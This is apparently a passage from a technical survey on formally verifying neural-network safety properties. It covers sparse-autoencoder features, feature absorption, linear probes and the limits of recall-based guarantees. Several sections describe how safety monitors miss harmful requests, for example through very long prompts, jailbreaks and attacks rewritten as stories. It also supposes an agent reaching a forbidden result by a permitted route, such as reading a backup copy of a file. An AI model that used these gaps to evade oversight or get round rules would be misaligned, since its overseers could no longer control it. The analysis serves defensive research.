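A worst-case guarantee fails if there is a single violation, however slight, which can be too strict. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reads road signs. For a slightly altered picture, a verifier calculates that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't prove that the robot reads the sign correctly. But if every other score is lower, it can prove that the robot will read the sign as one of these two and not, say, as a speed limit. The robot could then slow down in either case.

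This lets an analyst rank errors by how serious they are, but the ranking depends on their judgement, as Marzari and colleagues accept. Treating "stop" as "yield" might be a minor error at an empty junction but a fatal one at a busy junction.

Probabilities offer another kind of grading. BEAVER calls a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability falls on responses that satisfy the oracle. A million requests that only just met this threshold would lead to about 100,000 violations. That might be acceptable for rude language but not for instructions that could kill someone, and the mathematics doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Probabilistic guarantees also weaken when combined. If two rules each hold with probability at least 0.95, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 0.90, whereas two rules that each always hold also always hold together.

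Graded results are hard to avoid when a rule depends on an uncertain classifier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that yes-or-no rules can use such a classifier only with an arbitrary cut-off, so it carries probabilities through the calculation instead. A valid calculation can still give a wrong conclusion if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, for example if it gives a 10% chance that an email is confidential when the real chance is 30%.

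A single scale may also be too crude. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) assesses judges on six safety-related criteria, whereas most evaluations use only "safe" and "unsafe". A specification with several criteria needs a rule for responses that do well on one and badly on another.

### Correctness relative to a model of the world

These difficulties are older than neural networks. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

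Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that a program and its specification both describe the world through a simplified model. A proof shows that the two descriptions are consistent with each other, but not that the model fits the world. If the designers didn't think of the moon when they wrote the program, they probably left it out of the specification too. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

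Even the specification for finding factors needs care. A program that has to find two numbers whose product is 14 can return 1 and 14. If the specification rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. The list of exceptions for everyday objects has no clear end. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract allows a refrigerator that flings objects across the room when someone opens the door. It also rules out good refrigerators, since any refrigerator will fail if a customer puts a running toaster inside. A verifier can't fill these gaps with common sense the way people reading the contract do.

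More recently, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the same point in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If so, even perfect verification against the stated requirements would leave most of the danger in place.

### How far partial specifications help

The usual reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Programmers have long proved narrow properties, such as that a program will eventually stop, or that it can't reach a deadlock, in which several processes wait for each other forever. Web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid use explicit secrecy to prevent data leaks, despite its known gaps. Smith agreed that proofs are useful, partly because trying to write one forces people to state their assumptions and often uncovers mistakes.

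Narrow properties work well in ordinary software for three reasons. The event they forbid happens inside the computer, so the formula can describe it directly. That event is bad in almost any context. And nobody has optimised the program to achieve the forbidden result by some other means.

Some rules for AI agents, such as "the agent never reads this file" and "the agent never sends money without approval", share the first two advantages, because software can detect the events they describe and there is little dispute about whether those events have happened. The third advantage is less secure, because an agent trained to complete tasks may find a permitted route to the same result, such as reading a backup copy of the file. The rule is still worth proving, but whoever writes it needs to search for such routes and can't assume they will be rare.

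The reply works much less well for what a model writes. "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" is a narrow requirement that few people would object to, but the bad event happens outside the computer and depends on what the reader already knows. Any oracle for it has to be a list of strings, a judge or something similar. Proposals for catastrophe detectors consider only the very worst outcomes, which reduces disagreement about what counts as bad, but they still need a program that can recognise those outcomes.

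Developers can improve a partial specification by looking for faults in it before proving anything. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI systems on its statements and revises those that turn out to be faulty. Developers could similarly test a safety specification by searching for outputs that satisfy the formula but that people consider clearly unsafe. A proof that a network satisfies the formula would not rule out these outputs.

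## Safety properties written in terms of learned features

Nobody has a formula that picks out requests about dangerous pathogens from their text. But a language model that reliably refuses such requests has to tell them apart from others somehow, and researchers may find a feature in its internal activity that seems to represent the concept. The proposal is to put that feature in the specification in place of the missing formula:

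for every request x in X, if a(x) > t, the model refuses x,

where a(x) is how active the feature is and t is a threshold. "Refuses" still needs an oracle, but recognising a refusal is much easier than recognising a dangerous request.

In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani argues that the field should aim for guarantees of this kind, such as a proof that a circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on a stated domain. Somani rejects the larger goal of proving that a model never produces harmful output, because no foreseeable technique could cover every input to a leading model.

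Advocates of the approach accept that such a result is formal only if the interpretation is right. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write specifications for image classifiers using concepts such as wheels and ears. They describe their verification as "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates", where a predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the input. If the pathogen feature really represents laboratory work in general, the theorem about it is still true, but it concerns laboratory work rather than pathogens specifically.

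### From activations to a theorem

A feature specification takes six steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and record its activity at some layer.
2. Learn features from these records, for example with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Label each feature.
4. Choose the threshold above which a feature counts as active.
5. Write the rule.
6. Give the network, the feature and the rule to a verifier.

Only the last step produces a proof, but the earlier steps determine what the proof is about, and they depend on which texts someone collected.

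*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates most of this sequence for ordinary classifiers. The tool runs the network on a set of inputs and records the activations of the neurons in one layer, along with the class the network predicts. It then learns a decision tree that predicts the class from those activations. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, such as "if neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off, the predicted class is 2". The tool tests the rules on fresh data and passes the one with the most support to Marabou, a verifier.

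On a network that reads handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove that any input satisfying a particular rule is classified as a 5. The rule covers 78% of the relevant test images, but most of the theorem follows directly from it. The rule uses the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, and requires the neuron for 5 to be above about 2,203 and those for eight of the other nine digits to be below 1,800. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, covers only 18% of the relevant test images. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that inputs satisfying this rule could not be mistaken for six of the other digits, but ran out of time on the remaining three.

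These proofs also don't cover every input that satisfies the rule, because Prophecy limits each pixel and neuron to the range found in the supporting training images. If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the region, first to the neuron values of a single image and finally to that image alone. The last attempt always succeeds, because it amounts to running the network once on that image. Readers therefore need to know which region Prophecy used to prove a rule.

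### Activation patterns as specifications

An earlier method makes the specification out of neurons that are usually on or usually off for one kind of input. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, include a neuron in the pattern for a digit if it is in the same state for at least a fraction δ of the training images of that digit. Lowering δ admits more neurons, so fewer images match the whole pattern. The test set has 980 images of the digit 0:

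| δ | Images of 0 that match the pattern | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues proved that, with δ set to 0.99, the network classifies every input that matches the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. The pattern matches 84% of the test images of that digit, while robustness proofs around the training images would have covered none of those test images. They suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit.

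The theorem links the pattern to the network's answer, not to what is in the picture. Geng and colleagues show a test image that matches a verified pattern for 1 but has the label 7. They attribute such cases to noisy labels, since the images look ambiguous to people too. That may be right, but the proof can't establish it. The theorem also doesn't cover the 16% of images of 1 that don't match.

### A second network as the predicate

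The condition in a rule can also come from a separate network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a network f that drives a car and a network g trained to detect stop signs. The property is that f slows down whenever g detects a stop sign. A verifier can treat the two networks as one large network and check this like any other property.

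If f and g both fail to recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the theorem can be true even though the car drives through the junction. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different architecture. This makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out, since snow may be rare in both datasets.

They tested the idea on small image classifiers by checking whether f assigns an image to a class whenever g does. This property held for all their traffic-sign networks, which took images of only 16 by 16 pixels. For handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it timed out.

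Mangal and colleagues take their predicates from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They average CLIP's internal representations of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction for "metallic", then learn a map from the classifier's internal activity to CLIP's. A typical property is that if the classifier outputs "truck", its internal activity represents wheels more strongly than ears.

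Before proving anything, they checked how often each such comparison held on real images and kept only those that held more than 95% of the time. This filter is sensible, but it is a test, not a proof. They also found images for which the map fails. In one, CLIP correctly recognises a plane, but the classifier's activity, translated into CLIP's terms, represents a ship. The verified properties held only in small regions of the classifier's internal activity, and some of the regions where every property held contained only a single point.

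### Safety features chosen by a language model

For a language model, someone has to decide which of thousands of features have to do with safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, do this for a reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences and helps to train other models. Their sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features. For each feature, they calculate

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

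where h⁺ is its total activity on the responses that people preferred, h⁻ its total activity on those they rejected, and C a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They then ask GPT-4o, a language model, to rate the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and keep the 32 features that get a 5.

On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Both saw the same samples of text that activated each feature, so their agreement is evidence that the ratings fit those samples. A safety rule also needs the features to activate on other harmful texts, and the agreement isn't evidence of that.

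A feature can also be relevant to safety without indicating danger. The top-ranked feature has a score of 0.59, and its GPT-4o-generated description is that it captures content promoting harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. Under the formula, a positive score means the feature was more active in the preferred responses. One possible reason is that good refusals often mention what is being refused. If so, a rule against ever activating this feature might forbid refusals.

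Shi and colleagues use the features to edit training data, not to prove anything. Flipping the preference labels on the few examples that scored highest on these features made the reward model much worse at safety but barely affected its scores on ordinary chat. The features are therefore useful for finding relevant data, even if they miss some cases.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full safety specification. It trains a classifier to detect concepts in a language model's activity, then combines the concepts into readable rules. For example, one phishing rule makes the model refuse if it is creating content that directs somebody to click a link, grant access or give personal information. A program applies these rules while the model runs.

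### How missed cases pass through the proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that the model refuses every request that activates the pathogen feature. What people want is for it to refuse every harmful request of this kind. The harmful requests that it answers fall into two groups:

P(harmful and answered) = P(harmful, feature active, answered) + P(harmful, feature inactive, answered).

The theorem makes the first term on the right zero. It doesn't affect the second, which is at most the chance that a request is harmful and leaves the feature inactive. So

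P(harmful and answered) ≤ P(harmful) × (1 − recall),

where recall is the proportion of harmful requests that activate the feature.

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 95%, the bound is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million. A service that gets 100 million requests a day would receive about 10,000 harmful ones and answer up to 500 of them. The real number could be lower, because the model may refuse some of these requests for other reasons.

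If developers had a test result instead of a proof, and it showed that the model refuses 99.9% of the harmful requests that activate the feature, the model would still answer about 10 of those 9,500 requests a day, in addition to the 500 that don't activate it. The proof rules out those 10 answers, whereas raising recall from 95% to 96% would prevent up to 100. A proof helps more against attackers, who would search for exceptions that ordinary tests miss. But attackers can also search for harmful requests that leave the feature inactive, which the proof doesn't cover.

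Developers can also get the same implication without proving anything about the weights. They can have a program read the feature and block the answer whenever the feature is active, as Rozenfeld and colleagues do. The bound on harmful answers is the same because it depends only on the feature's recall.

Recall is measured on one test set, so the safety claim is limited by what that set covers. Suppose the test requests were all direct questions, but a fifth of the harmful requests in real use are disguised as fiction, and the feature detects only half of those. Overall recall is then 86%, and the limit rises from 500 answers a day to 1,400, even though the theorem is unchanged.

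Requiring more than one concept can lower recall further. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that their classifier detects concepts correctly 95.5% of the time on average. If it detected each of two concepts in 95.5% of the relevant conversations, a rule that required both could miss up to 9% of them.

### What false alarms cost

A feature may also be active on harmless requests, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. The theorem guarantees that the model refuses these too. For this kind of rule, false alarms make the model less useful but don't weaken the bound on harmful answers.

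Lowering the threshold usually catches more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. With invented but plausible figures for the same service, the daily totals might be:

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless requests that activate the feature | Harmful requests answered, at most | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 500 | 100,000 |
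| Low | 99% | 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Even at the medium threshold, more than 90% of the requests the rule blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. As with BEAVER's 90% threshold, a proof can't determine which of the three thresholds to choose.

False positives become the more serious error when a rule permits a behavior only if a feature is active. Suppose the model may discuss lethal doses only when a "user is a doctor" feature is active. If the feature activates for someone who isn't a doctor, it lets a dangerous request through, whereas failing to activate for a doctor is merely an inconvenience. Whoever writes the rule has to work out which error matters more before deciding what to measure.

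### Features that are never active

Some proposed properties are unconditional. For example, "the deception feature is never active" means that the feature's activation a(x) is at most a threshold t for every input x in the domain. This can be true for reasons unrelated to honesty.

The feature may be dead, meaning that no input activates it. An example is a = ReLU(0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 2), where h₁ and h₂ always lie between −1 and 1. The expression in brackets is at most −1, so the feature is always zero, and interval arithmetic proves this in one step. Dead features are the easiest to verify, so if developers tried several features labelled "deception" and reported the ones that passed, they would tend to select dead ones.

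The label may also be wrong. A feature labeled "deception" because it was active on stories about poker players could stay inactive while the model misled a customer about a refund.

Conditional rules can be empty in the same way. The rule "whenever g detects a stop sign, f slows down" is true if g never detects anything. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a sparse autoencoder's constants on some safe features are so large that those features are active for every input. Those features would be perfectly stable under any attack, even if the underlying model were unsafe.

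Showing that the deception feature activates on known examples of deception rules out a dead feature. But those examples must come from outside the theorem's domain, because the feature provably never activates inside it. If the model does deceive anyone within the domain, the feature misses every case. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that never deceives there and with a feature that fails to detect deception there. Telling these apart requires looking for deception within the domain by some other method.

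The refusal rule is easier to check. Harmful requests within its domain can activate the feature, so testers can estimate recall on the kind of input the theorem covers.

### What would make such a specification sound

The missing premise in the pathogen example is that every harmful request in the domain activates the feature. If a verifier could also prove this, the two theorems would imply that the model refuses every harmful request. But stating the premise formally would require a formula for "harmful request", and the feature was used to avoid needing one.

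The link between a learned feature and a concept can be proved when the concept already has a definition. Gopinath and colleagues describe a method for networks like ACAS Xu, where the condition is about distances and angles. To prove that condition A implies output B, they look for a neuron pattern σ in a middle layer, then prove separately that A implies σ and that σ implies B. Each proof covers only part of the network, so it needs less computation. The pattern makes the proof easier, but it needs no label and doesn't help define safety, because the specification refers only to A and B.

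Even when a concept has no definition, we can still prove something about the features themselves. Geng and colleagues proved that no input can match the patterns for two different digits when δ is 0.99, but at 1.00 they could construct inputs that match any two. Such a check can expose a bad set of features, though a consistent set can still have the wrong labels.

Ladner and Althoff bound a different part of the link, the error a sparse autoencoder makes when it rewrites a model's activity. They call the autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model at some layer (this δ is unrelated to the one for activation patterns) if

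|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every coordinate i and every h in H,

where h is the model's activity at that layer, SAE(h) is the autoencoder's version of it, and H is a region meant to contain the activity produced by rewordings of a sentence. This matters when a proof replaces part of the model with the autoencoder, because δ limits how far the replacement can differ from the original. By training an autoencoder for GPT-2 with verification in mind, they reduced the certified bound at one layer by about 90%. However, they built H from sampled activity at each layer and have not yet proved that every rewording stays inside it.

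A small δ doesn't show that the features are labeled correctly. Ladner and Althoff also point out that even a faithful autoencoder may have no feature for some unsafe concept, in which case no rule can refer to it.

Testers can still bound recall statistically. Suppose they take 200 harmful requests at random from real use and find that 190 activate the feature. Recall on the sample is 95%, but they can conclude with 95% confidence only that true recall is at least about 91.6%. For the service in the earlier example, this raises the limit from 500 harmful answers a day to more than 800.

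Stronger claims need far larger samples. Recall would have to be 99.99% to limit the service to one harmful answer a day, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmful requests with no misses. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, people would have to read about 300 million requests to find that many. They couldn't use the feature to narrow the search, because that would leave out the requests it misses.

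## How reliably learned features match their labels

The 95% recall in the pathogen example was an assumption. Researchers rarely know a feature's true recall, because they label it by looking at texts that activate it, which doesn't show them the relevant texts it misses. Since 2024, several groups have measured how well features match their labels, and have found that some activate on the wrong inputs or fail to activate on the right ones.

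### One feature, unrelated meanings

Autoencoder features are usually more consistent than single neurons in what they activate on, but some still activate on unrelated things. Ladner and Althoff looked at Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as it processed the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". Of the eight most active features at the word "culture", four have labels about biology, such as mold growth or cellular processes. Another is labeled "cultural practices", which fits a different sense of the word. But another is labeled "copyright / licensing", which has no obvious connection with the request.

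A feature that doesn't match its label may respond to a mixture of things, or to one thing that the label describes badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, treat these as separate failures, since a better label can fix only the second. Their tool has several language models label each feature, compares the results, and directs people to the doubtful cases. They warn that the labels may agree only because the models share biases, and there is no list of correct labels to check them against.

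### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A feature can also fail on clear examples of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines features that detect the first letter of a word. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where a second feature that detects variants of that word is active instead.

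This happens because training penalises an autoencoder for using many features at once. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Its activity on "short" is then s + t, which the autoencoder can write in two ways:

with two features: 1 × s + 1 × t

with one feature: √2 × (s + t)/√2

Both ways reproduce the activity exactly. The second has one active feature instead of two, and a total activation of about 1.41 instead of 2, so its penalty is lower. The general feature then has to stay inactive on "short", or s would count twice. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

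An experiment on artificial data with four known directions confirmed the mechanism behind absorption. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general direction stopped activating wherever the specific one was active. Absorption provably lowers the training loss in this setting, so training the autoencoder more thoroughly wouldn't remove it.

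The language model could still use the information that the general feature missed. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter because it removed the feature's component along s. A feature can therefore be inactive while the model is using the concept in its label.

The same could happen to a safety feature. A feature for dangerous pathogens might be inactive on requests about anthrax if the autoencoder also has an anthrax feature. The refusal rule would then not apply to one of the best-known examples of a dangerous pathogen. A rule could name both features, but whoever wrote it would have to know about the anthrax feature.

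Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and found more in autoencoders with more features or a stronger penalty. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where a single feature takes over completely. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, also measures partial absorption and cases where several features take over.

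Newer designs, such as the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduce absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested sets of features of increasing size, which encourages the features in the smallest set to stay general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these autoencoders show substantially less absorption than other designs on Gemma 2 2B. However, *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that they don't identify which specific features belong to which general one, and a rule that named both the general and the specific features would need that information.

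### Features that miss similar texts

First letters are convenient to study because a program can check them. To test features for concepts without a definition, Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) took texts that activate a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. They didn't use the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

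Most features did well on this test. But among 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The generated texts didn't seem to be the cause. When people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, they judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts.

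About 94% of the well-labelled features activated on more than half of the similar texts. That is encouraging for exploring a model, but a safety rule needs sensitivity far above one half. The researchers also had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled, because those were too rarely active or didn't activate on short excerpts, so the sensitivity of those features is unknown. Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features.

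### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

People or models labelling a feature often look mainly at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested how recognisable features are at different activation strengths. The most recognisable features remained recognisable at all strengths, but accuracy in recognising the others fell sharply from the strongest activations to the weakest.

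Lowering a safety rule's threshold on the pathogen feature raises recall, but it also makes the rule depend on weak activations, where the label is least likely to be accurate. Somebody who checked only the 20 strongest examples would have no evidence about most cases the rule covers.

A better procedure is to sample texts from the feature's whole range of activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides texts into groups by how active the feature is, including a group where it is inactive, and uses all the groups to write the label. A language model then predicts from the label alone which group each new text came from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negative examples, in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Suppose a feature labelled "chemistry" activates only on organic chemistry.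 The label might do well when the negative examples are about sport and politics, but it would fail when they are about the chemistry of metals.

A label that predicts activations well may still not describe anything the model has learned. Ladner and Althoff note that Heap and colleagues found similar label scores for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights and those trained on trained networks.

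### Features that change with the training seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights, then matched up their features. They counted matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which reads the model's activity, and the decoder, which reconstructs it. By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, and two for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

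Some of the features that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted the feature's activations well, but the closest match in the other run had an unrelated label. A developer who looked for safety-relevant features in a single autoencoder could miss some that another seed would produce.

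How much the learned features overlap between training runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with older ReLU autoencoders, and earlier researchers had reported more than 90% for small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also reported a more favourable result, based on 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. A feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

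Deleting the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly detected superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Together, they covered similar regions of the model's activity in every run, so the seed seemed to affect how an autoencoder divided a region more than whether it found the region. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs to build autoencoders with more stable features and nearly the same accuracy.

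A simple precaution is to base a safety specification only on features that reappear across random seeds, but this could exclude important ones. A feature active only on requests about pathogens would have almost no effect on average performance, yet it could still matter for safety.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

A rule about an autoencoder's features cannot cover the part of a model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this missing part matters for safety. They trained two linear probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, one on the model's activity and the other on the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The missing part mattered more when the prompts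 were unfamiliar. The probe trained on the reconstruction performed only 0.0018 worse than the other on test prompts like those in training, but 0.048 worse on prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text added to get round a model's refusals). Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the larger gap only to 0.039.

### How features respond to rewording

Ideally, harmless changes of wording leave the important features active. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five model families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen trained by DeepSeek. They used three levels of paraphrase. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, and the second replaced every content word before a chosen target word. For the third, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target word.

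For each sentence, they recorded the model's activity at the target word under all the paraphrases. They then defined a box around these records, in which each coordinate could take any value in its observed range. They searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets. For example, two sets of 20 with 10 features in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

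| Autoencoder for | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Each number is for the layer with the lowest overlap. For GPT-2, 0.27 corresponds to about eight or nine shared features out of 20, and 0.05 to about two. GPT-2's autoencoder had the lowest overlap and its transcoder the highest, with 0.70 after one synonym and 0.38 after full rephrasing. A transcoder is a stand-in that reproduces a layer's computation instead of its activity.

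These numbers describe the worst points the search found, and many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. In the request about culturing a sample, for example, the search removed all four biology features from the top eight. One of the synonym swaps used to build that box was "someone" to "somebody", but the result doesn't show that typing "somebody" would remove the features. An attacker has to send actual text, so overlaps measured on real paraphrases could be considerably higher.

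GPT-2 also predicted a different next token for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If a model processes two sentences differently, an accurate autoencoder should show different features for them, so some of the lost overlap is not an error of interpretation. Ladner and Althoff's overlap scores don't separate changes in the model's processing from errors of interpretation.

### Certified bounds on the mismatch

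To isolate the autoencoder's own error, Ladner and Althoff used δ-equivalence, their limit on how far its output may differ from the model's activity over a region. For a transcoder, the limit applies to the difference between its output and that of the part of the model it replaces. The smallest valid δ is usually too hard to compute, so they found a lower bound by searching for bad points and an upper bound with a verifier. In the first layer they reported for Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym, and 0.187 and 1.935 for full rephrasing. Each case took about a minute and a half on a laptop. In GPT-2's later layers, the lower bound rises along with the upper one, so the growing error is not just a result of loose verification.

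The verification-aware training that reduced the certified bound at GPT-2's sixth layer by 90% also cut the average number of active features there from 74 to 14. The bound was still large, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, even though no coordinate in a typical region could move by more than 0.69 in either direction. For very small regions, where coordinates could move by only 0.01, the retrained autoencoder had a worse median bound than the original, 30 instead of 11.

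The same calculations can show which features are sure to remain among the most active. Suppose that only the top two matter, and that over the region four features have these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Feature A is sure to stay in the top two, because B is the only other feature that can reach 5. B might drop out, because both A and C can exceed 3. When Ladner and Althoff applied this test to GPT-2, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they remain there throughout a region. The others may remain too. Since the retrained autoencoder was much closer to the model, Ladner and Althoff think the low number is partly due to the model's own instability.

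A safety rule usually needs a feature only to stay above a threshold, not to stay in the top 20. The ranges can show whether it does. With a threshold of 2.5, for instance, both A and B would certainly trigger the rule everywhere in the region.

### Detecting harmful requests on unfamiliar inputs

A specification can use a linear probe instead of an autoencoder feature. The probe learns its concept from examples that people labelled, so nobody has to guess afterwards what it represents. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoder features to work better than probes on unfamiliar prompts, because a rule based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data.

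The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder's features on unfamiliar prompts. Its AUROC was above 0.999, meaning it almost always scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit that data and worked well on similar test prompts, but they lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

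Other comparisons are less one-sided, though few favour autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoder features sometimes performed better on individual datasets but didn't improve results consistently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports accuracies on familiar data of about 0.8 for the best features and 0.9 for linear probes in detecting whether a question is answerable. Results varied widely on other datasets, where a few features matched the probe. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than autoencoder features did. They also cite work by Anthropic in which features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

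Features helped find faults in the data. In the DeepMind experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, so part of the linear probe's success may be due to the autoencoder.

Researchers disagree about what the comparison shows about autoencoders. In an online discussion, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not give better classifiers, so the experiment was not a fair test of whether the features are real. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find it. Another commenter suggested that the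 model might have its own concept, closely correlated with harmful intent but not identical to it. A feature for that concept could help predict the model's behaviour but still be wrong for a rule about what people consider harmful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 the team had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to methods it could test on practical tasks.

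Linear probes can fail badly too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on inputs unlike the training data. The table shows the proportion of attacks each detector missed.

| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
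|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging scores over all tokens fails on long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the average. If 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and the 900,000 tokens of code around them each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The selected probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, so the surrounding code can't dilute the signal. Going further in this direction causes false alarms, as with one design that missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

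A proof that the model refuses whenever the averaging probe flags a request would cover less than 1% of these long attacks. This is consistent with the near-perfect AUROC in the earlier DeepMind experiment, because the cyberattack requests were harder to tell apart from legitimate ones, and AUROC measures whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, not how many exceed a threshold.

The better designs informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also take little compute, and accuracy improved further when a language model classified the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

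### Which errors a formal bound can cover

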